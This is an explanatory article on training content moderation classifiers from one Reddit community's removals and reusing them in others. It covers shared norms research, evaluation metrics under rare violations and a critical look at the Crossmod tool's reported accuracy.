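# Moderation models shared between online communities: accuracy, fairness and human review

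## Volunteer moderation and how a classifier is moved between communities

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments stay up on a website. On Reddit, Discord and Twitch, volunteers do much of this work in separate communities with their own rules. Software helps them find the comments that need a decision. One such tool is a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new text into categories. Comments that moderators have already removed are the obvious examples to train it on, but most communities have too few of them to train a useful classifier. A small community can instead use a classifier trained on removals from larger ones.

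Researchers call this cross-community learning. A source community supplies the past decisions, and a target community uses the resulting model. An in-domain model learns from the same community that uses it. A borrowed model helps only to the extent that moderators in both communities would remove the same things. Most of this research concerns Reddit, which has many communities and publicly marks where a moderator has removed a comment.

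### How a subreddit is run

Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, and over 130 million daily visitors, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)* describes two layers of rules. Company staff enforce a sitewide Content Policy, and under it, the users who create and maintain each subreddit write and enforce local rules.

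A local rule has a short title and a longer explanation. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) gives an example from r/Minecraft, "Keep self-promotion to a minimum", which allows moderators to remove posts after "excessive" self-promotion and lets them decide how much is excessive. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), Leibmann, Weld and colleagues collected 67,545 different local rules from 5,225 communities.

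Moderation teams are mostly small. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 moderators and found that 59% of the subreddits they moderated had between two and ten moderators. Of those surveyed, 43 spent one to five hours a week moderating and 34 spent more than ten. Nobody on such a team can read everything in a busy community, so moderators rely on users and software to find problem comments. Users can report comments, AutoModerator, a configurable program, can flag or hold back comments that match patterns the moderators have written, and Reddit's own spam filters catch some more. These comments all go to the moderation queue, a list from which a moderator can approve a comment, remove it, mark it as spam or lock the thread around it. All but four respondents used the queue, and several pointed out that comments held back by AutoModerator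 are visible nowhere else.

AutoModerator usually looks for specific words, phrases or patterns (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). That makes it fast and predictable, but a pattern that catches a slur also catches a comment quoting the slur to complain about it. Song, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *ModSandbox*, found that moderators spend a lot of time checking that their patterns work as intended. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) worked as Reddit moderators for over a year, interviewed 16 others, and concluded that moderators needed tools to audit and tune the program. Moderators still rely on it. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, obtained the private moderation logs of 126 subreddits, in which bots took 73% of all actions. Reddit announced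 in August 2026 that newer tools would eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, though The Next Web reports that existing set-ups will not change until moderators have helped to test the replacements.

A trained classifier can run at the same point as AutoModerator, checking each new comment and sending suspicious ones to the queue. It learns from past decisions, so it needs no hand-written list of patterns.

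### Why most communities lack the data

The dataset that Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) released in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* shows the shortage of examples. Over ten months, they gathered more than 3 million removed comments from 41,097 subreddits. They wanted at least 5,000 from a subreddit before training a classifier on it, and only 100 subreddits had that many. Those 100 accounted for 2.8 million of the removals, while the other 41,000 or so averaged fewer than twenty each.

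Waiting to collect more examples does not help much. The median subreddit in Li and colleagues' logs received a little over 100 comments a day. If 5% of those broke a rule and the moderators caught every one, collecting 5,000 examples would take almost three years, and some of the rules would probably have changed by then. A new community starts with no examples. The 5,000 was the researchers' own cut-off, and a classifier can learn something from fewer, but twenty examples are too few to cover the many ways people break even one rule.

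### From removals to a model in another community

Reddit replaces the text of a removed comment with "[removed]", so Chandrasekharan and Gilbert saved comments as users posted them, from May 2016 to March 2017. A day later they requested each comment again, and if it had been removed, they took the text from their own copy. This gave them 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded about 100,000 warnings that AutoModerator had posted and more than a million replies to removed comments. They excluded the replies because moderators had told them that removing a comment sometimes removes its replies too, whatever the replies contain.

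For each of the 100 subreddits, they then combined the removed comments with an equal number of randomly chosen unremoved ones and labelled each comment as removed or unremoved. The fastText library represents each word and short run of words by a vector, which is a list of numbers, and represents a comment by the average of its vectors. Training adjusts the numbers so that a boundary separates the averages for removed comments from the rest as well as possible. Averaging loses most of the word order, and the classifier gets only the comment, without the conversation around it.

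Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, built similar models with a small neural network. They trained on 70% of the comments from each subreddit and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The network also averages word vectors, then combines the results into a single number z and converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score near 1 means the comment resembles those that moderators removed. The score is not the probability of removal on the live site, because half of the training comments had been removed, while moderators remove only a small fraction of comments on the site.

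Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software acts. Park and colleagues used 0.5. Raising the threshold produces fewer flags but misses more violations. A team that wants the software to suggest comments for its review queue can use a lower threshold than a team that lets it remove comments without human review.

In its simplest form, moving the model to another community requires no further training. The model scores a comment from the target community using the same vectors and the same calculation. The score now estimates whether the source community's moderators would have removed the comment if someone had posted it there. With several source communities, one can run each community's model on the comment and count how many predict removal, as Chandrasekharan and Gilbert did with all 100 classifiers. However, this procedure doesn't account for the target community's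 own rules. If the source community welcomes links to members' video channels, its model will probably miss the self-promotion that r/Minecraft forbids.

### What a removal records

The label "removed" distinguishes a removal from an author's own deletion, which Reddit marks as "[deleted]", as *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) explains. But it doesn't show whether a volunteer moderator or a paid Reddit administrator made the removal, or whether it was a person or a bot. In Li and colleagues' logs, bots removed 4,508 comments a day and people removed 1,477. A classifier that learns from public removals may therefore be partly relearning the word lists that moderators gave to AutoModerator.

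The reason for the removal is usually missing as well. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert knew that moderators had removed a comment but not which rule it had broken. They also could not account for how active each moderation team was. Another moderator might have decided the same case differently, and any bias in the original decision passes into the label.

Unremoved comments are even harder to interpret. A moderator may have read and approved one, or no moderator may have seen it, and outsiders cannot tell which. Li and colleagues class approvals as invisible to non-moderators, although human moderators in their logs approved about 1,000 comments a day. In training, a violation that no moderator saw counts as an acceptable comment.

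Park and colleagues estimated the number of these unseen violations in 97 of the most popular subreddits. They counted a comment as a violation if it broke one of eight norms that most large subreddits share, including norms against personal attacks, bigotry and pornographic links. From each subreddit they drew 5,000 random unremoved comments from May 2016 to March 2017, and up to 2,000 from the last three weeks of December 2020. They ran their 97 classifiers on every comment and flagged those that at least 80 would have removed. Crowd workers who had passed a test then read a sample of the flagged comments, with three workers per comment. A separate check found that about 1% of comments below the cut-off also broke a norm. The researchers combined the violation rates from both groups to get their estimate, and resampled the data 1,000 times to get the margins of error.

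They estimated that 6.25% of unremoved comments broke a shared norm in 2016–17 (95% confidence interval 5.36% to 7.13%), and 4.28% in December 2020 (2.50% to 6.26%). Moderators had removed only 4.86% of the violations in the earlier period and 10.54% in the later one.

This creates two problems for anyone training on such data. First, about one in sixteen of the "acceptable" comments from 2016–17 was probably a violation. Second, the figures imply that only about 30% of the comments moderators removed in that period, roughly 0.8 million out of some 2.7 million, violated the shared norms. The rest presumably broke local rules or were offensive only in context, so they are likely to be the least useful to another community.

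The 5% is an average. In 2016–17 the rate ranged from 0.90% in r/AskHistorians to 14.46% in r/politics, and there is no comparable estimate here for small subreddits. The crowd workers judged each comment in isolation and ignored local rules, so the true share of rule-breaking comments was probably higher. But some of the 97 communities tolerate vulgarity or political abuse that the study counted as a violation.

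### Measuring errors when violations are rare

To test a classifier, researchers compare its flags with what moderators did. A flag can be right (a true positive, TP) or wrong (a false positive, FP). A comment that the model leaves alone can be acceptable (a true negative, TN) or a violation that it missed (a false negative, FN). Most of the usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = TP/(TP + FP), the share of flagged items that moderators would remove.
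- Recall = TP/(TP + FN), the share of removable items that the model flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low.
- False positive rate = FP/(FP + TN), the share of acceptable items that the model wrongly flags.

All four change with the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable comment, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

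The in-domain classifiers of Chandrasekharan and Gilbert reached a mean F1 of 71.4%, and those of Park and colleagues 72.3%. Both figures come from data with equal numbers of removed and unremoved comments. On such data, a program that flagged every comment would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%.

Balanced data also hide the effect of the base rate, the share of all comments that break a rule. Suppose a model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and 5% of 10,000 comments break a rule. The model flags 400 of the 500 violations and 1,900 of the 9,500 acceptable comments, so its precision is 400/2,300, or about 17%. On a balanced test, its precision is 80%.

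| Of 10,000 comments | 5% break a rule | 50% break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 400 of 500 | 4,000 of 5,000 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 1,900 of 9,500 | 1,000 of 5,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 17% | 80% |
| F1 | 29% | 80% |

AUC would not show the difference either, because recall and the false positive rate are the same in both columns. Plain accuracy, the share of all comments that the model classifies correctly, is misleading here. It is 80% in both cases, but a program that never flagged anything would score 95% on the realistic sample.

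These numbers are close to what happened in practice. In one of Park and colleagues' resamples for r/videos, the combined classifiers flagged 25% of unremoved comments, and only about a fifth of the flagged comments were violations. Of the unflagged comments, 1% were violations. These figures imply a recall of about 87% and a false positive rate of about 21%. (The paper reports a recall of 0.99, but that seems to be based on the 1%, which is the share of unflagged comments that were violations, not the share of violations that the classifiers missed.) This precision was acceptable for a research project with paid annotators, but a volunteer working through a queue would spend most of the time approving harmless comments. For half of the flags in the worked example to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4%.

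## 2017–2018: Borrowing data from other communities and measuring shared norms

The earliest cross-community experiments used ordinary posts from other communities, but not their moderation decisions. In *The bag of communities*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2017) compared posts from a moderated site with text from nine other internet communities, some notorious for abuse and others friendly. A year later, three of the four researchers and others trained a classifier on moderators' removals for each of 100 subreddits to estimate which norms the subreddits had in common.

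### Comparing a post with nine communities

The name "Bag of Communities" plays on "bag of words", a standard way of representing a text by the words it contains. Bag of Communities instead represents a text by its similarity to nine communities. These came from 4chan, a group of lightly moderated message boards; Reddit; Voat, a site much like Reddit but with looser rules; and MetaFilter, a heavily moderated discussion site. According to Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, five were full of abuse and four were positive and supportive.

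For each new post, the software calculates how closely the language resembles that of each of the nine communities. A classifier uses these nine scores, s₁ to s₉, as features, the measurements on which it bases its prediction. The simplest classifier would compute a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + … + w₉s₉, and flag the post if the sum passed a threshold. Similarity to 4chan would raise the sum and similarity to MetaFilter would lower it. Eric Gilbert, one of the researchers, similarly said that a post closer to MetaFilter is more likely to deserve its place, while one closer to 4chan should perhaps come down.

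The source posts don't have to be labeled by hand because each post's community serves as its label, though a very rough one. People on 4chan write plenty of harmless posts, so the classifier may mistake a harmless joke in 4chan slang for abuse, or match a politely worded insult to MetaFilter. Two posts can also resemble each other only because they are about the same subject.

The researchers tested two versions on a target that the paper's abstract calls only "a major Internet community". The static version used no examples from the target and matched its moderators' decisions about 75% of the time. The dynamic version also learned from batches of those moderators' decisions, and its accuracy reached 91.18% after 100,000 moderated posts.

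How good 75% accuracy is depends on the share of abusive posts in the test. If only 5% of posts broke a rule, a model that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate, so the test presumably contained a much larger share. The 91% result is also out of reach for the communities that most need to borrow data. A subreddit with 100 comments a day would take almost three years to collect 100,000, and its moderators would have to judge every one. The static result is the relevant one for a new community, but it comes from a single large site that may have had more in common with the nine sources than a small hobby forum would.

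The abstract also reports that the dynamic model beat in-domain methods throughout. The dynamic model used the target's own labels as well, so this is good evidence that the borrowed text helped. Georgia Tech's account goes further, reporting that the static model also beat an in-domain model. This could easily be true early on, when an in-domain model has few examples to learn from.

### One classifier for each of 100 subreddits

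Data from the nine communities could show roughly what abuse looks like, but communities also remove jokes, spoilers and adverts, and they differ about which of these to remove. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied how much they differ in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*. They collected the 2.8 million removed comments that Chandrasekharan and Gilbert later released, and trained the 100 fastText classifiers on them. Removals per subreddit ranged from 5,616 in r/jailbreak to 184,168 in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. They left out 18 subreddits where most comments were not in English.

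The researchers used "norm" for any consistent pattern in what moderators remove, whether or not a written rule covers it. Norms are hard to compare because a comment normally appears in only one community. If the moderators of r/science remove a joke, there is no record of what the moderators of r/nba would have done with it. The researchers therefore ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million comments, producing about 283 million predictions of whether a given subreddit's moderators would remove a given comment. Each comment's agreement score, from 0 to 100, was the number of classifiers that predicted removal.

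Comments with very high scores were candidates for macro norms, which most of the subreddits enforce. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* gives the threshold as at least 96 of the 100 classifiers, while Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) give it as at least 85. Both list practically the same eight norms, but the 2019 paper took its list from the earlier work, so it doesn't replicate the result.

To find norms that only some subreddits share, the researchers grouped subreddits with similar predictions. They represented each subreddit as a point in a space with 2.8 million dimensions, one for each comment. Before grouping the subreddits, they compressed this space with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points differ most. They needed 81 dimensions to keep 90% of the variation, when about 100 would have kept all of it. This suggests that a handful of types cannot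 explain the differences between subreddits.

They then used k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its own group. They tried up to 20 groups and chose ten because, except for an early peak at a smaller number, that gave the clearest separation between groups. They took the meso norms from the six groups that contained several subreddits and the micro norms from the four that contained only one each.

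To find what was distinctive about a group, the researchers took each comment and divided the share of the group's classifiers that predicted its removal by the share of the other classifiers that did. If 20 of a group's 22 classifiers predicted that a joke would be removed, and 10 of the other 78 did too, the ratio would be 91% to 13%, or about 7. For each group, they kept the 1% of comments with the highest ratios.

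A computer then sorted the selected comments by topic using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together and treats each set as a topic. Three annotators each read ten comments for every topic, wrote down which norm the comments seemed to violate, and settled their disagreements. They therefore read only about 100 comments for the macro norms.

### The norms they found

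The eight macro norms prohibit:

- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
- claims that the other person is too sensitive
- abuse and criticism of moderators
- verbal attacks on Reddit or on particular subreddits
- links to pornography
- opposing views about Donald Trump, with the forbidden side depending on the subreddit

There were 21 meso norms, and some apply to more than one group. The table gives a few for each group.

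| Subreddits in the group | Some of its members | Examples of what the classifiers would remove |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | r/politics, r/nba, r/SuicideWatch | Criticism of other users' opinions, excessive hedging, Wikipedia links used as evidence |
| 22 | r/AskHistorians, r/science, r/NeutralPolitics | Jokes, sarcasm, personal reactions, small talk |
| 18 | r/worldnews, r/pics, r/explainlikeimfive | Memes as replies, comments that only say thanks |
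| 6 | r/Overwatch, r/wow, r/hearthstone | Links to illegal live streams, offers to trade game items, personal anecdotes |
| 4 | r/churning, r/nosleep, r/pokemontrades | Complaints about the state of things, replies that only acknowledge a good point |
| 3 | r/videos, r/gifs, r/OldSchoolCool | Promotional spam, hostility towards Muslims and immigrants |

The subreddits are grouped by how they moderate, so a group often includes subreddits on different subjects. The separate subreddits for supporters of Trump and of Hillary Clinton were both in the group of 43.

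The 15 micro norms came from r/AskReddit, r/askscience, r/BlackPeopleTwitter and r/creepyPMs. The classifier for r/askscience would remove comments offering theories that people half remember from school, which suits a forum where scientists answer questions. The norms in r/creepyPMs, which the researchers describe as a support forum, prohibited arguing with the original poster or pointing out flaws in a post. The classifier for r/AskReddit would remove comments that referred to historical events or used Wikipedia as a source, although the subreddit had no written rule against either.

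Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that far more of the norms were missing from the written rules than appeared in them. They suggested that a new community could start with the macro norms, but they doubted that some of these, such as the common ban on criticising moderators, would be good defaults.

### Do classifiers agree because moderators agree?

No moderator took part in the study after the original removals, so agreement between moderators is inferred from agreement between models. The models were mediocre even on the communities they were trained on, where their average F1 of 71.4% was only a few points better than flagging everything.

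Averaging over many weak models can still work well if their mistakes are unrelated. If each classifier wrongly flagged 30% of acceptable comments, independently of the others, the chance that at least 85 of the 100 would flag the same acceptable comment would be effectively zero. However, these classifiers used the same algorithm and settings and learned from the same ten months of Reddit. If they all learn to associate swearing with violations, a friendly comment with a swear word gets a high agreement score.

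If all 100 moderation teams would remove a comment, and each team's classifier has a 71% chance of catching it, again independently of the others, at least 85 classifiers would flag it only about once in a thousand cases. So the comments that reached 85 or 96 votes must have been unusually easy to recognise, probably because they contained words that turn up in removed comments everywhere. The method is therefore good at finding norms against slurs and crude insults, but it can easily miss a norm that people break in many different words.

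This affects one of the more surprising results, that hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared as a norm violation in only one group of three subreddits. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that most of Reddit did not seem to treat it as one. Their example comment complains that a country has to "import rubbish from other countries". Because the comment contains no slur, a classifier that averages word vectors might well miss it, even in a subreddit whose moderators would have removed it at once.

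The classifiers also scored only comments that a moderator somewhere had already removed, so the study didn't test how often they would agree on an acceptable comment. Park and colleagues' r/videos result gives some idea, since at least 80 of their 97 classifiers flagged a quarter of the comments that had stayed up. It is hard to believe that the moderators of 80 subreddits would delete that many. Agreement should be more reliable among removed comments, where violations are much more common, but the result shows that dozens of these classifiers can easily be wrong about the same comment.

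Even when the classifiers correctly predict removals, the reasons for removal may differ between subreddits. Under the norm about Trump, for example, a subreddit for his supporters and one for his opponents remove opposite opinions. The 100 subreddits also include r/gonewild and r/NSFW_GIF, which exist for sexual images, so if moderators there remove pornographic links, they are presumably removing spam. The reason may not matter for borrowing a classifier, as long as the same comments are removed, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to explain a removal to the user.

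The evidence for the meso and micro norms is weaker. There is always a top 1% of comments, so the procedure produces candidates for a group even if its classifiers differ from the rest only by chance. Some of the resulting norms look doubtful. For example, it seems unlikely that 43 large subreddits, including r/politics and r/nba, had a policy against hedging. The annotators couldn't name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined. The researchers gave three possible reasons: noise from the classifiers, the annotators' unfamiliarity with the subreddits, and the missing conversation around each comment.

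The method probably missed some shared norms as well. A classifier learns only from violations that people commit and moderators remove. If nobody has ever posted a spoiler in a subreddit, its classifier cannot learn that the moderators would object to one. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call norms like this passive norms. Some of the agreement may also come from AutoModerator's removals, if moderation teams banned the same words. Those teams agree about the words, but they might well disagree about many of the comments that contain them.

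I would trust the macro list for slurs and direct insults, where the wording is unmistakable and most people would expect moderators to object.

### The same norm with different tolerance

A norm shared by many communities can mean different things in each. Under a typical rule such as "Be civil", moderators have to decide how rude is too rude. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same removals to look for these differences. They excluded three subreddits that no longer existed, leaving 97, and added unremoved comments from October and November 2016.

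The Partial Attention Transformer was designed to show which words led to a prediction. It splits each training comment into two pieces, a random stretch of words and the words around it. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, processes the pieces separately and gives each one a number for removing the comment and a number for keeping it. If the removal numbers add up to r and the keeping numbers add up to k, the predicted probability of removal is e^r/(e^r + e^k). Because each piece gets its own numbers, the trained model can also score a short phrase by itself.

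The researchers trained one such model for each subreddit. They then collected phrases of up to nine words or word fragments from 60 of the subreddits and scored each phrase with every model. A few rows from the resulting large table of phrases and communities show how much the scores can differ.

| Phrase | Average score | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
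| Russian | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| holy shit | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Tesla | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

In r/politics, "Russian" scored high because users were accusing each other of being Russian spies. In r/Games, the names of places such as Utah and San Francisco scored high, which Kim and colleagues attribute to strict enforcement of the rule against off-topic comments. Many subreddits have such a rule, but few seem to apply it so strictly. The names of some games and companies also scored high. When the researchers read the comments, they found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which an outsider could not have guessed from a rule about low-quality comments.

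For personal attacks, they grouped phrases whose scores rose and fell together across subreddits. Direct insults to someone's intelligence had the highest average score, 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between subreddits. Phrases that question someone's competence, such as "you have no idea", averaged 0.56. One subreddit was unusually tolerant of blunt personal advice, and another of phrases that address people as "you". The researchers suggest that direct advice is normal in communities where people ask for it.

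This supports the idea that communities differ in what they consider acceptable, though some of the evidence is weak. The milder "attack" groups contain phrases as ordinary as "you are" and "keep your", and their averages are close to 0.5, the score for a phrase that gives the model no information. The groups were only weakly separated. Some of the variation between subreddits may also come from the models themselves, since their training data ranged from 2,600 to 248,000 comments. The study compared communities that broadly expect civility, but it did not pair subreddits with identically worded civility rules.

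The findings about moderators are directly relevant to the macro norms. The word "mod" alone scored from 0.18 to 0.99, with an average of 0.68. Kim and colleagues therefore had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50, which suggests they had learned to flag any mention of moderators, not only abuse. There is no reason to think that averaging word vectors would prevent this in simpler classifiers. If they do the same, high agreement on comments about moderators is weak evidence that the comments were abusive.

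Because the artificial comments might have sounded unnatural, the researchers also checked real ones. In 16% of the subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained "mod". This figure overstates the removal rate on the live site, because half of all comments in the dataset were removals, while the researchers estimate that moderators remove about 5% of comments in practice. At that rate, 90% in the dataset corresponds to about 32% on the live site. Mentioning a moderator was still risky in these subreddits, but about two in three such comments would have stayed up, and a borrowed classifier might flag them all.

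### Choosing whose data to borrow

If communities share some norms and not others, a small one should borrow from those that moderate as it does. Chandrasekharan and colleagues noted that their classifiers reached an F1 of only about 68% for subreddits with fewer than 5,000 removals. They proposed to supplement such a classifier with others from similar communities, and to give more weight to a source whose classifier often agrees with the target's. One way to write this is

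p = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ)

where pₖ is the prediction of source k and wₖ is the number of comments that both its classifier and the target's would remove.

The proposal wouldn't work for a new community, because calculating the weights requires the target to have its own classifier. The weights also favor sources that flag too much, because they count only agreement on removals. A source classifier that flagged every comment would agree with the target's classifier on everything the target would remove, so it would get the largest possible weight. Counting the comments that both classifiers would leave up, too, would correct this.

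Results from Kim and colleagues suggest how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring differences between communities. They trained ordinary BERT classifiers in two ways and tested both on 100 comments from each of the 97 subreddits. Separate models for each subreddit reached an average F1 of 0.81 and an AUC of 0.90. One model trained on the combined data of 60 subreddits, with no information about where a comment came from, reached 0.73 and 0.80. The shared model still ranked comments far better than chance, but it was considerably less accurate than the separate models. Part of the gap may instead be due to the shared model having no training data from 37 of the test subreddits.

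Adding a subreddit's official rules to the prompt did not raise the average F1 of the version of ChatGPT tested, which was 0.70 when the prompt named the subreddit and 0.68 when it included the rules. The rules did help in some subreddits. In r/fantasyfootball they raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, though BERT trained on that subreddit's removals reached 0.82. Phrases such as "should I use" were strong signs of removal there, probably because a rule forbids separate threads about a user's own team. The models could not see which thread a comment belonged to, so they learned the typical wording of such questions and would also flag them where they were allowed.

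A community can also borrow only the parts of another community's moderation that it wants. To allow this, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert released a second dataset of more than 40,000 removed comments, sorted by macro norm. A community that objects to personal attacks but welcomes criticism of its moderators could train a model on the first group of comments and leave out the second. However, a topic model sorted the comments by picking, for each norm, the 5,000 or so that best fitted a corresponding set of words, so a comment can be wrongly labelled a personal attack because of its vocabulary alone. The groups are similar in size because of this method, so their sizes don't show how often people break each norm.

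Researchers have kept training models, including language models in 2024 and 2025, on the 2016–17 removals, so any peculiarities of Reddit during the 2016 American election carry over into later work. *Crossmod* (2019) was the first to build a moderation tool on this data, combining the predictions of many subreddits' classifiers.

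## 2019: Crossmod, a shared model for Reddit moderators

Crossmod is an open-source tool that checks Reddit comments and recommends some for removal. Eshwar Chandrasekharan, Eric Gilbert and two colleagues presented it in the paper *Crossmod* as a "sociotechnical" system, meaning they designed the software around its users.

### What moderators needed

The researchers first interviewed 11 active moderators from 10 subreddits, who described the limits of their automated tools and how a new system could extend those tools. The researchers based Crossmod on these interviews. As far as its developers knew, it was the first open-source AI moderation system that moderators had helped design.

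Gilbert also worked on the AutoModerator study by Jhaver and colleagues, which found a need for audit tools and for a repository where moderators could share their tools. MIT Technology Review (2019) described AutoModerator's drawback: "Humans still have to clean up after it."

A repository would save a new team from writing every pattern itself, but a shared pattern catches only wording its author anticipated. Crossmod instead lets communities share what they have learned from past decisions.

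Moderators still make the final decision. *Watch Your Language* (2023), a study of moderation by language models, describes Crossmod as showing moderators candidates for removal, based on what happened to comments in other communities. It also notes that moderators often want to decide borderline cases themselves. Human review also makes mistakes less harmful, since a wrong flag takes up a moderator's time but doesn't by itself remove a comment.

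### From many votes to one flag

Crossmod makes its predictions with an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose outputs it combines. The classifiers work directly on a comment's text (*Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities*, 2021).

Park and colleagues flag a comment when at least 80 of 97 classifiers vote to remove it, and they describe Crossmod's approach as similar.

The study's first author read 1,000 comments to check how the number of votes related to actual norm violations. About 1% of the comments with fewer than 80 votes broke a shared norm. The share rose to 9.5% for 80 to 84 votes, 12% for 85 to 89, and 28% for 90 or more. The votes therefore rank comments usefully, but most of the comments that 90 or more classifiers voted to remove broke none of the eight norms. Some may have broken a local rule, which this check did not cover.

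The threshold largely determines how much work the tool creates for moderators. In r/videos, about 16,000 comments a day stayed online in 2016–17, and the ensemble flagged a quarter of them at a threshold of 80. Trained crowd workers took about ten seconds to judge a comment. At that speed, a moderator would need about eleven hours to review each day's 4,000 flagged comments, so a volunteer team would need a much higher threshold.

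Because the classifiers are separate, a community can also choose which ones to use. A political forum, for example, could leave out those trained on communities that remove all arguments, without retraining the others.

Voting protects against errors specific to a few communities, but not against errors that most of the classifiers share. For example, Kim and colleagues found that 16 of 60 classifiers flagged every harmless mention of a moderator, but those 16 would supply only 27% of the votes, far short of an 80% threshold.

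Crossmod would also be harder to audit than AutoModerator, a drawback for moderators who wanted better ways to audit their tools. A moderator who finds a bad AutoModerator decision can look for the pattern that caused it and rewrite it. Crossmod doesn't show which part of a comment led to the flag, as *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* points out. *MoMoE* (2025), a later system that also combines models from several communities, adds written explanations that show how confident the models are and where they disagree.

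### The test on two large subreddits

The researchers tested Crossmod in a controlled environment that simulated live conversations from two subreddits, each with more than 10 million subscribers. Four moderators then reviewed comments that Crossmod had scored. Its recommendations matched their decisions 86% of the time, and its recall was over 87.5%. The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged.

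How impressive the accuracy is depends on how many of the reviewed comments deserved removal. If that share is b, then

accuracy = b × recall + (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate)

With an accuracy of 86% and a recall of 87.5%, each value of b implies a different false positive rate and precision.

| Share of reviewed comments that the moderators would remove | Implied false positive rate | Implied precision |
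|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.1% | 25% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 85% |
| 83% | 21.3% | 95% |

Only the last row is consistent with the 95.3%. If all the figures describe the same set of comments, the moderators wanted to remove about 83% of everything they reviewed. Out of 1,000 comments, they would have removed 833, and Crossmod would have flagged 729 of those. It would also have flagged 36 of the 167 they would have kept. A program that flagged every comment would have been 83% accurate, only three percentage points below Crossmod.

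The same calculation implies that the moderators would also have removed 104 (44%) of the 235 comments that Crossmod left alone. The corresponding figure in Park and colleagues' check was about 1%, but they counted only violations of shared norms.

It is very unlikely that 83% of comments picked at random from a large subreddit would warrant removal. The moderators may have been extremely strict, or the sample may have contained far more high-scoring comments than an ordinary thread does. A sample with too many high-scoring comments would also overstate recall. Most comments on a live site get low scores, so even a small proportion of violations among them adds up to many misses, and a sample with few low-scoring comments leaves most of those misses out.

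The 95.3% may also come from a separate batch of flagged comments, in which case the 83% doesn't follow. The accuracy and recall could then come from a more ordinary sample, but the precision on that sample would be lower. At a base rate of 5%, three out of four flags would be wrong. The 95.3% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often flags would be correct in a moderator's live queue.

### Why almost all the flagged comments were still online

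The four reviewers judged that 95.3% of the flagged comments should be removed, and 98.3% were still on Reddit when the researchers wrote the paper. At least 93.6% were therefore both still online and removable in the reviewers' judgment. *Watch Your Language* says Crossmod has "significant alignment" with human moderators. Crossmod did largely agree with the four reviewers, but moderators on the live site had removed almost none of the same comments.

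One explanation is that everyday moderation misses most violations. The low removal rates that Park and colleagues estimated are good independent evidence for this. A comment may never reach the moderators' queue if no user reports it and it doesn't match a filter pattern.

Removal rates for different kinds of violation fit this explanation. In 2016–17, moderators removed about 35% of comments with pornographic links and 26% of those that abused or criticised moderators. They removed only about 4% of comments with misogynistic or vulgar slurs and 4% of inflammatory political claims. Software can recognise a link to a pornographic site, and moderators are likely to notice complaints about themselves, but an insult deep in a long argument is easier to miss.

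Subreddits with more moderators per comment also had fewer violations left online, even after the researchers controlled for the subreddit's topic. In their model, doubling the number of moderators for the same number of comments is associated with about 40% fewer violations. This is a correlation, and well-staffed subreddits may differ in other ways, but it would be expected if moderators were missing comments for lack of time.

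The other explanation is that the reviewers were stricter than they would be in their daily work. Saying "I would remove this" in a study has no consequences. On the live site, a removal may lead to an angry message, an appeal or a complaint about censorship, so a moderator may leave a mildly rude comment up. Moderators also look at the surrounding thread and the user's history. An insult looks much worse on its own than in a thread where the two people have been joking for ten comments.

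Knowing that software had picked out a comment could also make a reviewer look for something wrong with it. Park and colleagues deliberately did not tell their crowd workers that software had done so. Those workers also judged comments in isolation. They found that only about one in five flagged comments broke a shared norm, whereas Crossmod's reviewers would have removed 95.3%.

Part of that gap arises because the crowd workers could object only on the basis of eight norms, while a moderator can apply every local rule. Crossmod may also have used a stricter threshold. But the gap is still large enough to cast doubt on the 95.3%. If Crossmod had flagged a quarter of all comments, as the similar ensemble did in r/videos, 95.3% would mean that moderators wanted to delete almost one comment in four.

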